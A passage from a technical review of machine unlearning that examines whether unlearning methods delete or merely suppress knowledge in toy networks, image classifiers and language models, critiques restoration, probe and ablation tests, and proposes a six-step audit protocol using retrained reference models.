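The bias repair fails if suppression can also change the encoder. When the encoder learned at the same rate as the decoder, the length of B's encoder vector fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then gave an AUROC of only 0.501, and the score of a linear probe on the hidden vector fell from 0.867 to 0.511. In a deeper network, one trainable layer between the frozen encoder and the output was enough to make the repair nearly useless, with an AUROC of 0.538 compared with 0.787 before suppression.

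To test whether the penalty on B's output causes the shrinking, as one would expect, the researchers took the 30 networks they had suppressed with a frozen encoder, unfroze the encoder and continued training in three ways.

| Further training | Length of B's encoder vector | AUROC of a linear probe for B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B in the data | 0.0025 | 0.508 |
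| The other 15 outputs, with B always zero | 0.2000 | 0.702 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 |

Training the other outputs almost eliminated B's vector, even though B's own output had no loss, whereas training B's output alone hardly shortened it.

The reason is interference. B shares the hidden vector with the other features, so whenever B is present it shifts their outputs slightly. Since B occurs independently of them, these shifts are pure error. If B's encoder vector has length v, another output picks up B with weight c, and B's magnitude has variance σ², then B adds

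c²v²σ²

to that output's mean squared error. Halving v cuts this cost to a quarter. Before suppression, B's own output needed the signal, so there was also a benefit to keeping v large. Suppression removed most of that benefit and left the cost. Samanta and colleagues prove a general version of this for a fixed decoder, and show that gradient descent in small enough steps then shrinks every part of B's vector that affects the other outputs.

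The result depends on B being independent of the other features. If B usually occurred together with A, part of B's signal would help reconstruct A, and training could preserve that part. Facts in a language model are rarely independent of everything else the model has to predict, so ordinary training after unlearning may not remove them in this way.

Even in the autoencoder, a more flexible probe made of decision trees could still detect B after suppression with a trainable encoder, with an AUROC of 0.722, down from 0.931. This may be because the inputs are sparse. The 15 other features are all absent about 21% of the time, and in those cases any nonzero hidden vector, however small, reveals B. Recognising only those cases would give an AUROC of about 0.69. When the researchers added noise equal to 10% of the hidden vector's original typical size, the trees' AUROC fell to 0.502, about chance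 level.

### Reading a forgotten rule from the weights

In a second kind of small network, stored knowledge is visible directly in the weights. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks with one hidden layer on logical formulas such as "(x₃ and x₆) or (x₂ and x₄)", where every variable is 0 or 1. Each bracketed part is a clause, and the formula is true if at least one clause is true.

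A neuron can detect the first clause by computing ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is 1 only if both variables are 1. Trained networks learn a looser version of this, spread over several neurons, and variables from the same clause have similar weights into those neurons. For formulas with two variables per clause, Adler and colleagues could almost always recover the whole formula from a well-trained network. They ignored the signs of the first-layer weights and paired each variable with the one whose weights were most similar.

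These networks also contain suppressors before any unlearning. Some neurons fire on variables from different clauses and lower the output, which cancels false positives from the neurons that detect clauses.

In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) treated each clause as a concept and tried to remove one or two clauses from a network using gradient ascent, task vectors or distillation. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the target clause, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Distillation trains a new, randomly initialized network to imitate the old one on data without the target clause. The researchers tuned each method on one formula until the network no longer detected the target clause but still detected the others.

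Gradient ascent and task-vector unlearning barely changed the direction of the weights that encode the target clause. The cosine distance from the original weights was at most 0.017, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular. After distillation, the distance was about 1. With task vectors, the input weights of the suppressing neurons turned more than those of the detecting neurons (0.017 compared with 0.004). This is a faint hint that unlearning acts partly through existing suppressors, but both changes are tiny and the researchers did not ablate the neurons to check.

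They then trained the unlearned networks for up to 60 steps (the paper also calls them epochs) and recorded when each could again detect 80% of the cases that satisfy the target clause. The table covers formulas whose clauses share no variables. The medians include only runs that reached 80%.

| Unlearning method | Later training data | Median steps to 80% | Runs that never reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
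| Gradient ascent | Target clause only | 7 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | All clauses | 9 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | Other clauses only | 37 | 54% |
| Task vector | Target clause only | 10 | 0% |
| Task vector | All clauses | 10 | 0% |
| Task vector | Other clauses only | 14 | 17% |
| Distillation | Target clause only | 17 | 0% |
| Distillation | All clauses | – | 100% |
| Distillation | Other clauses only | – | 100% |

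After gradient ascent or task-vector unlearning, many networks detected the target clause again even though the new data did not contain it. This was more common when clauses shared variables. With task vectors, every such run then reached 80%, in a median of six steps.

However, the 80% criterion has the weakness that the absolute-value repair exposed. It counts correct detections but not false alarms, so a network that answered "true" to everything would pass. That could explain why the distilled networks appeared to relearn the clause in 17 steps from examples that all satisfied it, but never from a mixture of clauses. Kodama and colleagues instead suggest that the new network's encoding has little room for another clause. The distilled networks' failure to recover the clause when trained only on other clauses still suggests that the old weights contributed to recovery in the other two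 methods.

To find out how recovery happens, the researchers checked whether later training moved a clause's weights back toward the original network. They divided the length of the part of the movement parallel to the direction back by the length of the whole movement. If the way back is (3, 4) and training moves the weights by (1, 0), the parallel part has length 0.6 and the whole movement has length 1, so the fraction is 0.6. After task-vector unlearning, training on unrelated clauses gave average fractions between 0.96 and 1.00. Random movements of four to eight weights would average only about 0.3 to 0.4.

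Kodama and colleagues conclude that recovery mostly reverses the erasure. This is plausible because detection did return, but the fraction is weaker evidence than it looks. It ignores sign, so moving further away from the original would also score 1. Symmetry could also raise the fraction. All the variables in a clause play the same role, so unlearning may change all their weights by roughly the same amount, and so may later training. The two changes would then lie along the same line even if the second didn't undo the first. Running the same measurement on networks that never learned the clause would help separate these explanations.

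### From small networks to language models

Checking inputs that lack the forgotten feature is just as necessary in a language model. When Samanta and colleagues tried their bias repair on a small transformer, the average probability of the suppressed token rose from 0.0031 to 0.0035. But raising a token's logit always raises its probability if the other logits stay the same. Without a comparison with text where the token doesn't belong, the increase is not evidence that the model recovered anything.

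The contrast between edited and newly trained networks also appears in language models. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, then trained it further to match the outputs of a model trained only on English. The two models' outputs became almost identical, but the first model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

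Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove that models with identical outputs can respond differently to even one step of training. Suppose two models both output 2x, but one computes an internal feature 2x and multiplies it by 1, while the other computes x and multiplies it by 2. A gradient step on the final weight is proportional to the feature, so the same training example changes that weight twice as much in the first model. The change is then multiplied by a feature twice as large, so the first model's output moves four times as far. Retraining can therefore reveal internal differences that comparing the original outputs would miss.

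The recovery rates do not apply to other networks. The distances in Kodama and colleagues' networks suggest that unlearning lasts longer when it moves the weights further, and Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues found this in image classifiers (*From Dormant to Deleted*). For many methods, training on retained images alone raised accuracy on forgotten ones from about 50% to nearly 100%, while a model trained from scratch without the forgotten images stayed at 50%. Methods that moved the weights further from the original resisted this recovery better.

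In language models, the distance that unlearning moves the weights is a poor predictor of how much the model recovers when retrained. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 unlearned Llama models after retraining on a mixture of forgotten and retained data. The rank correlation between distance and recovery was −0.36, where −1 would be perfect prediction. The correlation was −0.78 for a measure of whether unlearning had changed the weights most important for the forgotten data and spared those important for other data. This is partly because the gradient on a weight is proportional to the activity of its input, so if the input is inactive on retained data, training on that data can't undo a change to the weight.

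Recovery also depends on how the new training data is worded. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, used gradient ascent to make a Llama 2 model forget the names of invented authors. After 50 unlearning steps, training on other facts about the same authors did not bring the names back, but training on questions that asked for different authors' names in the same sentence form restored the forgotten names within a few updates.

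## A restoration test of twelve unlearning methods, and what other tests miss

Samanta and colleagues knew what every number in their network did, so they could restore a suppressed output by putting back one saved bias. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with ordinary image classifiers. They applied 12 unlearning methods, each meant to make a classifier forget one class of image, then put back part of the original model's internal activity to see whether the classifier could recognize that class again.

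### Finding and restoring the features of a class

The classifier was ViT-B/16, a 12-layer transformer that splits an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. It had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a very large set of labelled photographs. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned it on two ten-class datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. The class to forget was birds in CIFAR-10 and gas pumps in ImageNette.

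They first split the activations at a layer into separate features with a sparse autoencoder. It encodes each activation as a longer list of features, keeps only the largest few (16 for CIFAR-10, 32 for ImageNette) and learns to rebuild the activation from those. The researchers discarded features that never fired or always fired, then scored the rest by how well they identified the class:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

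Precision is the probability that the input belongs to the class when the feature is active. Recall is the probability that the feature is active when the input belongs to the class. A feature with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8 scores about 0.85. The researchers selected the 20 highest-scoring features for birds and the 40 highest-scoring for gas pumps. Removing a class's features lowered accuracy on that class by 83 to 99 percentage points, depending on the layer and dataset, and changed accuracy on the other classes by about half a point at most.

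Unlearning might reorder the features, so that the seventh feature in the original model corresponds to the twelfth in the unlearned one. Jang and colleagues therefore paired the two models' features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the best total match. But the algorithm pairs every feature, so it would find a match even for one that unlearning had destroyed.

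To restore the class, they ran the same image through both models. If a selected feature had the value o in the original model and u in the unlearned one, they changed it to

u + α(o − u)

They then decoded the features and ran the unlearned model's remaining layers on the result to get a prediction. If accuracy on the forgotten class rose, they counted the class as suppressed rather than deleted.

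Setting α to 1 would return each feature to its original value, but Jang and colleagues used α = 10. If o is 2 and u is 0.5, the feature becomes 0.5 + 10 × 1.5 = 15.5, almost eight times its value in the original model. The later layers therefore receive a greatly exaggerated version of the class.

### Which methods passed

The table shows percentage accuracy on the forgotten class. On ImageNette, every method had an accuracy below 1% before restoration, and the last column shows the highest accuracy after restoration at any of the three layers.

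| Method | How it unlearns | CIFAR-10, before | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | ImageNette, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | Trains the pretrained model on the other nine classes | 0.0 | 95.7 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.0 |
| Finetune | Continues training on the other classes | 46.9 | 45.9 | 51.3 | 94.0 | 84.7 |
| AdvNegGrad | Raises the loss on the class and lowers it on the others | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.0 |
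| RandomLabel | Trains on the class with random labels | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Bad-T | Imitates an untrained network on the class | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 7.4 |
| SCRUB | Moves away from the original model's outputs on the class | 6.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| SalUn | Uses random labels, but changes only the most relevant weights | 0.0 | 63.3 | 72.8 | 96.3 | 100.0 |
| CF-K | Fine-tunes only the last k layers on the other classes | 12.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 27.2 | 0.2 |
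| EU-K | Resets the last k layers and retrains them | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L1-Sparse | Fine-tunes while pushing weights towards zero | 0.0 | 97.6 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| SSD | Shrinks the weights most important to the class | 1.3 | 2.2 | 26.4 | 48.3 | 38.6 |
| UNSIR | Damages the class with noise, then repairs the others | 0.0 | 38.5 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 82.3 |

Eight methods exceeded 80%, the level Jang and colleagues highlight, on both datasets. EU-K, Bad-T, CF-K and SSD never did, and only EU-K stayed at 0% throughout. SSD's 48.3% is far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

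EU-K may have passed without deleting anything from the layers tested. It freezes the layers before the last k, so the original and unlearned models have identical activations at those layers. This makes o − u zero, and the procedure has nothing to restore even though every feature of the class is intact. If the tested layers were frozen, unlearning would only have stopped the later layers from using those features. The same could be true of CF-K. The paper does not state whether layers 8 to 10 were among those reset.

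Depth mattered more on ImageNette. After RandomLabel, restoring the gas pump class gave 4.3% at layer 8, 82.8% at layer 9 and 99.8% at layer 10. Jang and colleagues infer that complex datasets concentrate information about a class in deeper layers. However, restoring at a deeper layer also leaves fewer later layers that could fail to pass information about the class to the output.

### Where the restored information comes from

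The main objection to this test is that the restored values come from a model that still recognises birds. Recovery may therefore show only that the unlearned model's later layers can use the information when someone supplies it.

The closest thing to a control is the Retrain model, which was fine-tuned without birds. Restoration still raised its accuracy on them from 0% to at least 95.7%. Jang and colleagues attribute this to features that survive from pretraining, which is plausible because ImageNet-21K contains many birds. But this means Retrain had already seen birds before fine-tuning, so it is an imperfect control. Its score after restoration is also about as high as those of the worst unlearning methods, so a high score can't show that a method removed less than retraining would.

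The size of the intervention suggests another explanation. Retrain had no birds in its training data, so training only lowered its "bird" output when features of the other nine classes were present. If the exaggerated features push the activation far from all nine classes, Retrain could predict "bird" by elimination. Restoring 20 random features by the same amount would test this, as would applying the procedure to images of other classes. Jang and colleagues report only the accuracy on the forgotten class after restoration.

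A better control would exclude birds from pretraining too. It should start from the same initial weights as the original model, because networks with different initial weights may encode the same feature along different directions. If restoration worked in this control, the later layers could identify birds without having learned to, so recovery would not be evidence of hidden knowledge. If restoration failed in the control but worked after RandomLabel, the unlearned model must have kept something from its training on birds.

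In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a control of this kind in a language model. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on all the invented authors in TOFU and another on the same data without the forget set. The second copy correctly predicted 61% of the tokens in the forget set's answers, presumably because grammar and context make many of them predictable. The researchers then replaced the second copy's residual stream with the first copy's, at one layer and only at the position making the prediction. The second copy's accuracy rose to 100%, so its later layers could decode facts that it had never learned.

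For each token, restoration worked from some layer onward, but that layer varied widely between tokens. Kim and colleagues call it the boundary between forming an answer and reading it out, and argue that unlearning should disrupt only the forming. By that standard, restoration past the boundary is a poor test, because even a perfectly unlearned model would probably recover the answer.

Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by moving activations from the unlearned model into the original, so that any recovered information comes from the unlearned model. They validated their score on models trained without 10%, 50% and 100% of the forget set, and the 1-billion-parameter models scored 0.153, 0.496 and 1.000 respectively. They also compared 20 measures by how well each separated 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 trained without it. On this test, where chance is 0.5, their measure scored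 0.971, the logit lens 0.927, and ROUGE, which measures overlap with the correct answer, 0.722.

### Output accuracy and middle-layer readouts

A suppressor can reduce accuracy to zero while leaving the support for an answer intact. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) found a mismatch that accuracy did not reveal in image classifiers made to forget one class. The unlearning method SCRUB lowered accuracy on that class to 0% and kept it at 98.98% on the others, almost the same as a model retrained without the class.

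Yong and colleagues then compared the models' last hidden layers using centred kernel alignment, which is 1 when two models arrange the same images in the same way, apart from rotation and scale. On forgotten images, a retrained model had an average similarity of 0.800 to ten other retrained models. The original model's similarity to those ten was 0.580, and SCRUB's was 0.517. SCRUB had moved the representation further from those of the retrained models, although this measure can't show whether it still contained information about the forgotten class.

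Correct answers can also make unlearning look like it failed when it worked. The Llama model that never saw TOFU's forget set still predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, so an unlearned model with the same score may retain nothing from that set.

The logit lens can make ordinary suppression look like failed unlearning. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the lens to check whether knowledge is gone or only suppressed at the output. But head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small also suppresses tokens on normal text, leaving them readable in the middle of the network and absent from the output. Such opposition seems to be widespread. Ahmad and colleagues cite a finding by Oskin that, across 18 ordinary models, the contributions against the predicted token total a median of seven times those in its favour. The model can still predict that token because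 only the differences between logits matter.

The lens can miss knowledge as well, if a natural eraser has already removed the answer at the layer a researcher chooses.

### Probes, ablation and retraining

A probe can detect a class that a model never learned. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, fitted linear probes to the last hidden layer of image classifiers. In models retrained without one CIFAR-10 class, the probe recognised 77.35% of that class's images. On CIFAR-100, it recognised 85.20% in the retrained model, compared with 75.00% in the original. The probe is trained on labelled images that include the missing class, and features the model learned for other classes can be enough to distinguish it.

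Comparing the CIFAR-10 results with retraining changes their meaning.

| Model | Probe accuracy on the forgotten class (%) | Difference from retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.02 | +16.67 |
| Retrained without the class | 77.35 | 0 |
| SalUn | 92.57 | +15.22 |
| Random labels | 92.49 | +15.14 |
| SCRUB | 74.79 | −2.56 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.09 | −10.26 |

SCRUB's 74.79% is slightly below the retrained model's score, though it would look like a failure without that comparison. NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the class with training on the others, made the class harder to find than retraining did. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) also compares probe recovery with a retrained baseline.

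Like the lens, a probe can also mislead if a natural eraser acts before or after the layer it reads.

The main danger with ablation is that self-repair can hide a component's role, as happened with GPT-2 Small's name movers. If an auditor removes a component from an unlearned model and little changes, that component may still carry the knowledge.

Ablation can also produce a false positive. Removing head 10.7 makes repeated words more likely even in a model that has not undergone unlearning. If removing a component brings an answer back, the component was suppressing that answer, but the suppression may not have come from unlearning.

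Attribution has the same weakness as ablation. *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026) found that standard attribution checks missed some of the remaining influence, partly because of cancellation. For example, if an input raises an output by 0.7 along one path and lowers it by 0.7 along another, its total attribution is zero even though the model uses it along both paths.

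Retraining can bring an answer back by weakening whatever opposes it, including erasers that formed before unlearning, so fast recovery doesn't show that unlearning added suppressors. A model can also recover quickly without stored knowledge, because useful general features make a class easy to learn. Slow recovery can mislead too, as it did for the models in *DETER* that had learned to suppress biomedical text.

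Dolgova and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by retraining the reference models, which never saw the forget set, in the same way as the unlearned ones. They froze the features of small vision transformers, then trained a new output layer on the retained images and half of the forgotten ones. Unlearned models whose features differed more from the reference models' features also tended to differ more from them in accuracy on forgotten images after retraining. Some recovered more accuracy than the reference models and others less, so the least recovery is not necessarily the best result.

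### Comparing with a model that never saw the data

*Position* makes this comparison the definition of unlearning. Training is random, so the same data can produce many different models. Exact unlearning would produce models with the same distribution as retraining from scratch without the forget set. Approximate unlearning allows a small difference:

distance(unlearned models, retrained models) ≤ τ

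Researchers can choose how to measure the distance and how large τ may be, but the reference is always retraining without the forget set.

By this definition, suppression in an unlearned model is a fault only to the extent that its total amount differs from the amount in a retrained model. Suppose all the components that support an answer raise its logit, and all those that oppose it lower the logit, by the amounts below.

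| | Support | Opposition | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| First unlearned model | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Second unlearned model | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.3 |

All three models have the same output. Only the second unlearned model has more opposition than the retrained model (a difference of −0.5), and this excess hides an equal excess of support. An audit that treated all opposition as a sign of hiding would flag the retrained model too. The comparison has to use totals, because a head or neuron in one model may have no counterpart in another.

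Matching a retrained model can also require learning to use a signal that the original model ignored. Dolgova and colleagues constructed a dataset in which an easy signal always predicts the label. A second signal predicts the label in the retained data but is reversed in the forget set, and it is scaled so that the two effects cancel. A model trained on all the data ignores the second signal, but a model retrained without the forget set, however small that set is, relies on it almost entirely. A method that only removes things from the original model could not reproduce this reliance.

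In their experiments, the missing features also made models worse at a new task. The researchers removed 20% of CIFAR-100 and later trained a new output layer to classify flowers. Retrained models reached 90.29% accuracy, while models unlearned with random labels reached 75.46%.

A retrained model is the wrong standard when someone wants a model never to reveal a fact, because it may still give the "forgotten" answer if that fact appears elsewhere in the retained data. *Position* accepts this goal as legitimate but argues that it needs another name, such as suppression.

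Retraining a large language model can be impractical because it can require enormous computing power, and the original data or training pipeline may no longer be available. One retrained model may also not be enough, since retrained models differ from each other. Yong and colleagues trained ten image classifiers to estimate how large these differences normally are.

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) measured this variation in small and mid-sized language models. The models were trained on two sets of invented facts, one to forget and one to keep, and the reference was trained the same way without the first set. Retraining the reference with new random draws shifted its results on single facts by 0.93 nats at the 90th percentile, which changes a probability by a factor of about 2.5. A smaller difference between an unlearned model and a single reference could therefore be chance.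 The paper leaves larger models to future work.

When full retraining is impossible, *Position* recommends the best available substitute, such as repeating only the fine-tuning stage, running a smaller study or using a checkpoint from before the forget set entered training. An old checkpoint also lacks everything else the model learned after that point. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, going back to the starting checkpoint gave a loss of 6.6 on the facts the model should keep, compared with 2.4 for the reference.

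### A protocol for testing an unlearned model

The following steps would reduce the errors described above. Researchers have tried each one, but mostly in separate studies and often only on models that had not undergone unlearning.

1. **Train reference models without the forget set.** Several are better than one, and each later measurement should cover the original, unlearned and reference models. Yong and colleagues did this with image classifiers, and *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* with smaller language models.

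2. **Use several doses.** Weaken a suspected suppressor to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of its normal output, and separately weaken the signal it seems to oppose. Ahmad and colleagues varied signals in this way in intact models. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, varied the strength of a filter that subtracts forget-related features from TOFU models, and also trained retain-only models as references. The filter leaves the weights alone, so it is not a test of weight-based unlearning.

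3. **Ablate components together.** Remove a suspected carrier along with its possible backups, and suppressors in groups as well as singly. In models where two neurons carried a true-or-false verdict, Ahmad and colleagues found that weakening both could change later components by more than the sum of the separate effects. When they weakened only one, the other still carried part of the signal. Gong and colleagues also used joint ablation to find backup heads, again in an intact model.

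4. **Hold the final normalisation fixed.** Use the divisor from the unedited run, so that shortening the residual stream can't raise the remaining logits. Gong and colleagues did this when ranking backup heads. Neither they nor Ahmad and colleagues, who measured normalisation's share of compensation, applied the check to unlearned models.

5. **Include negative controls.** Make the same change on inputs where the forgotten answer would be wrong, and make changes of equal size to random components. Samanta and colleagues' absolute-value repair raised the suppressed output but failed the first of these controls. Dolgova and colleagues used random features as a control when they restored features from retrained models to models unlearned with SalUn. Restoring the right features recovered most of the lost accuracy on new tasks, while random ones did not.

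6. **Interpret recovery relative to the reference.** If an answer returns in the unlearned model but not in the references, the unlearned model probably still held it. If it returns equally in both, the intervention may have supplied the answer or released ordinary suppression.

Dolgova and colleagues come closest to the full protocol. They used retrained reference models, four strengths of restoration and random controls, but they studied image classifiers and did not test for self-repair. None of the studies described here applies all six steps to an unlearned language model.
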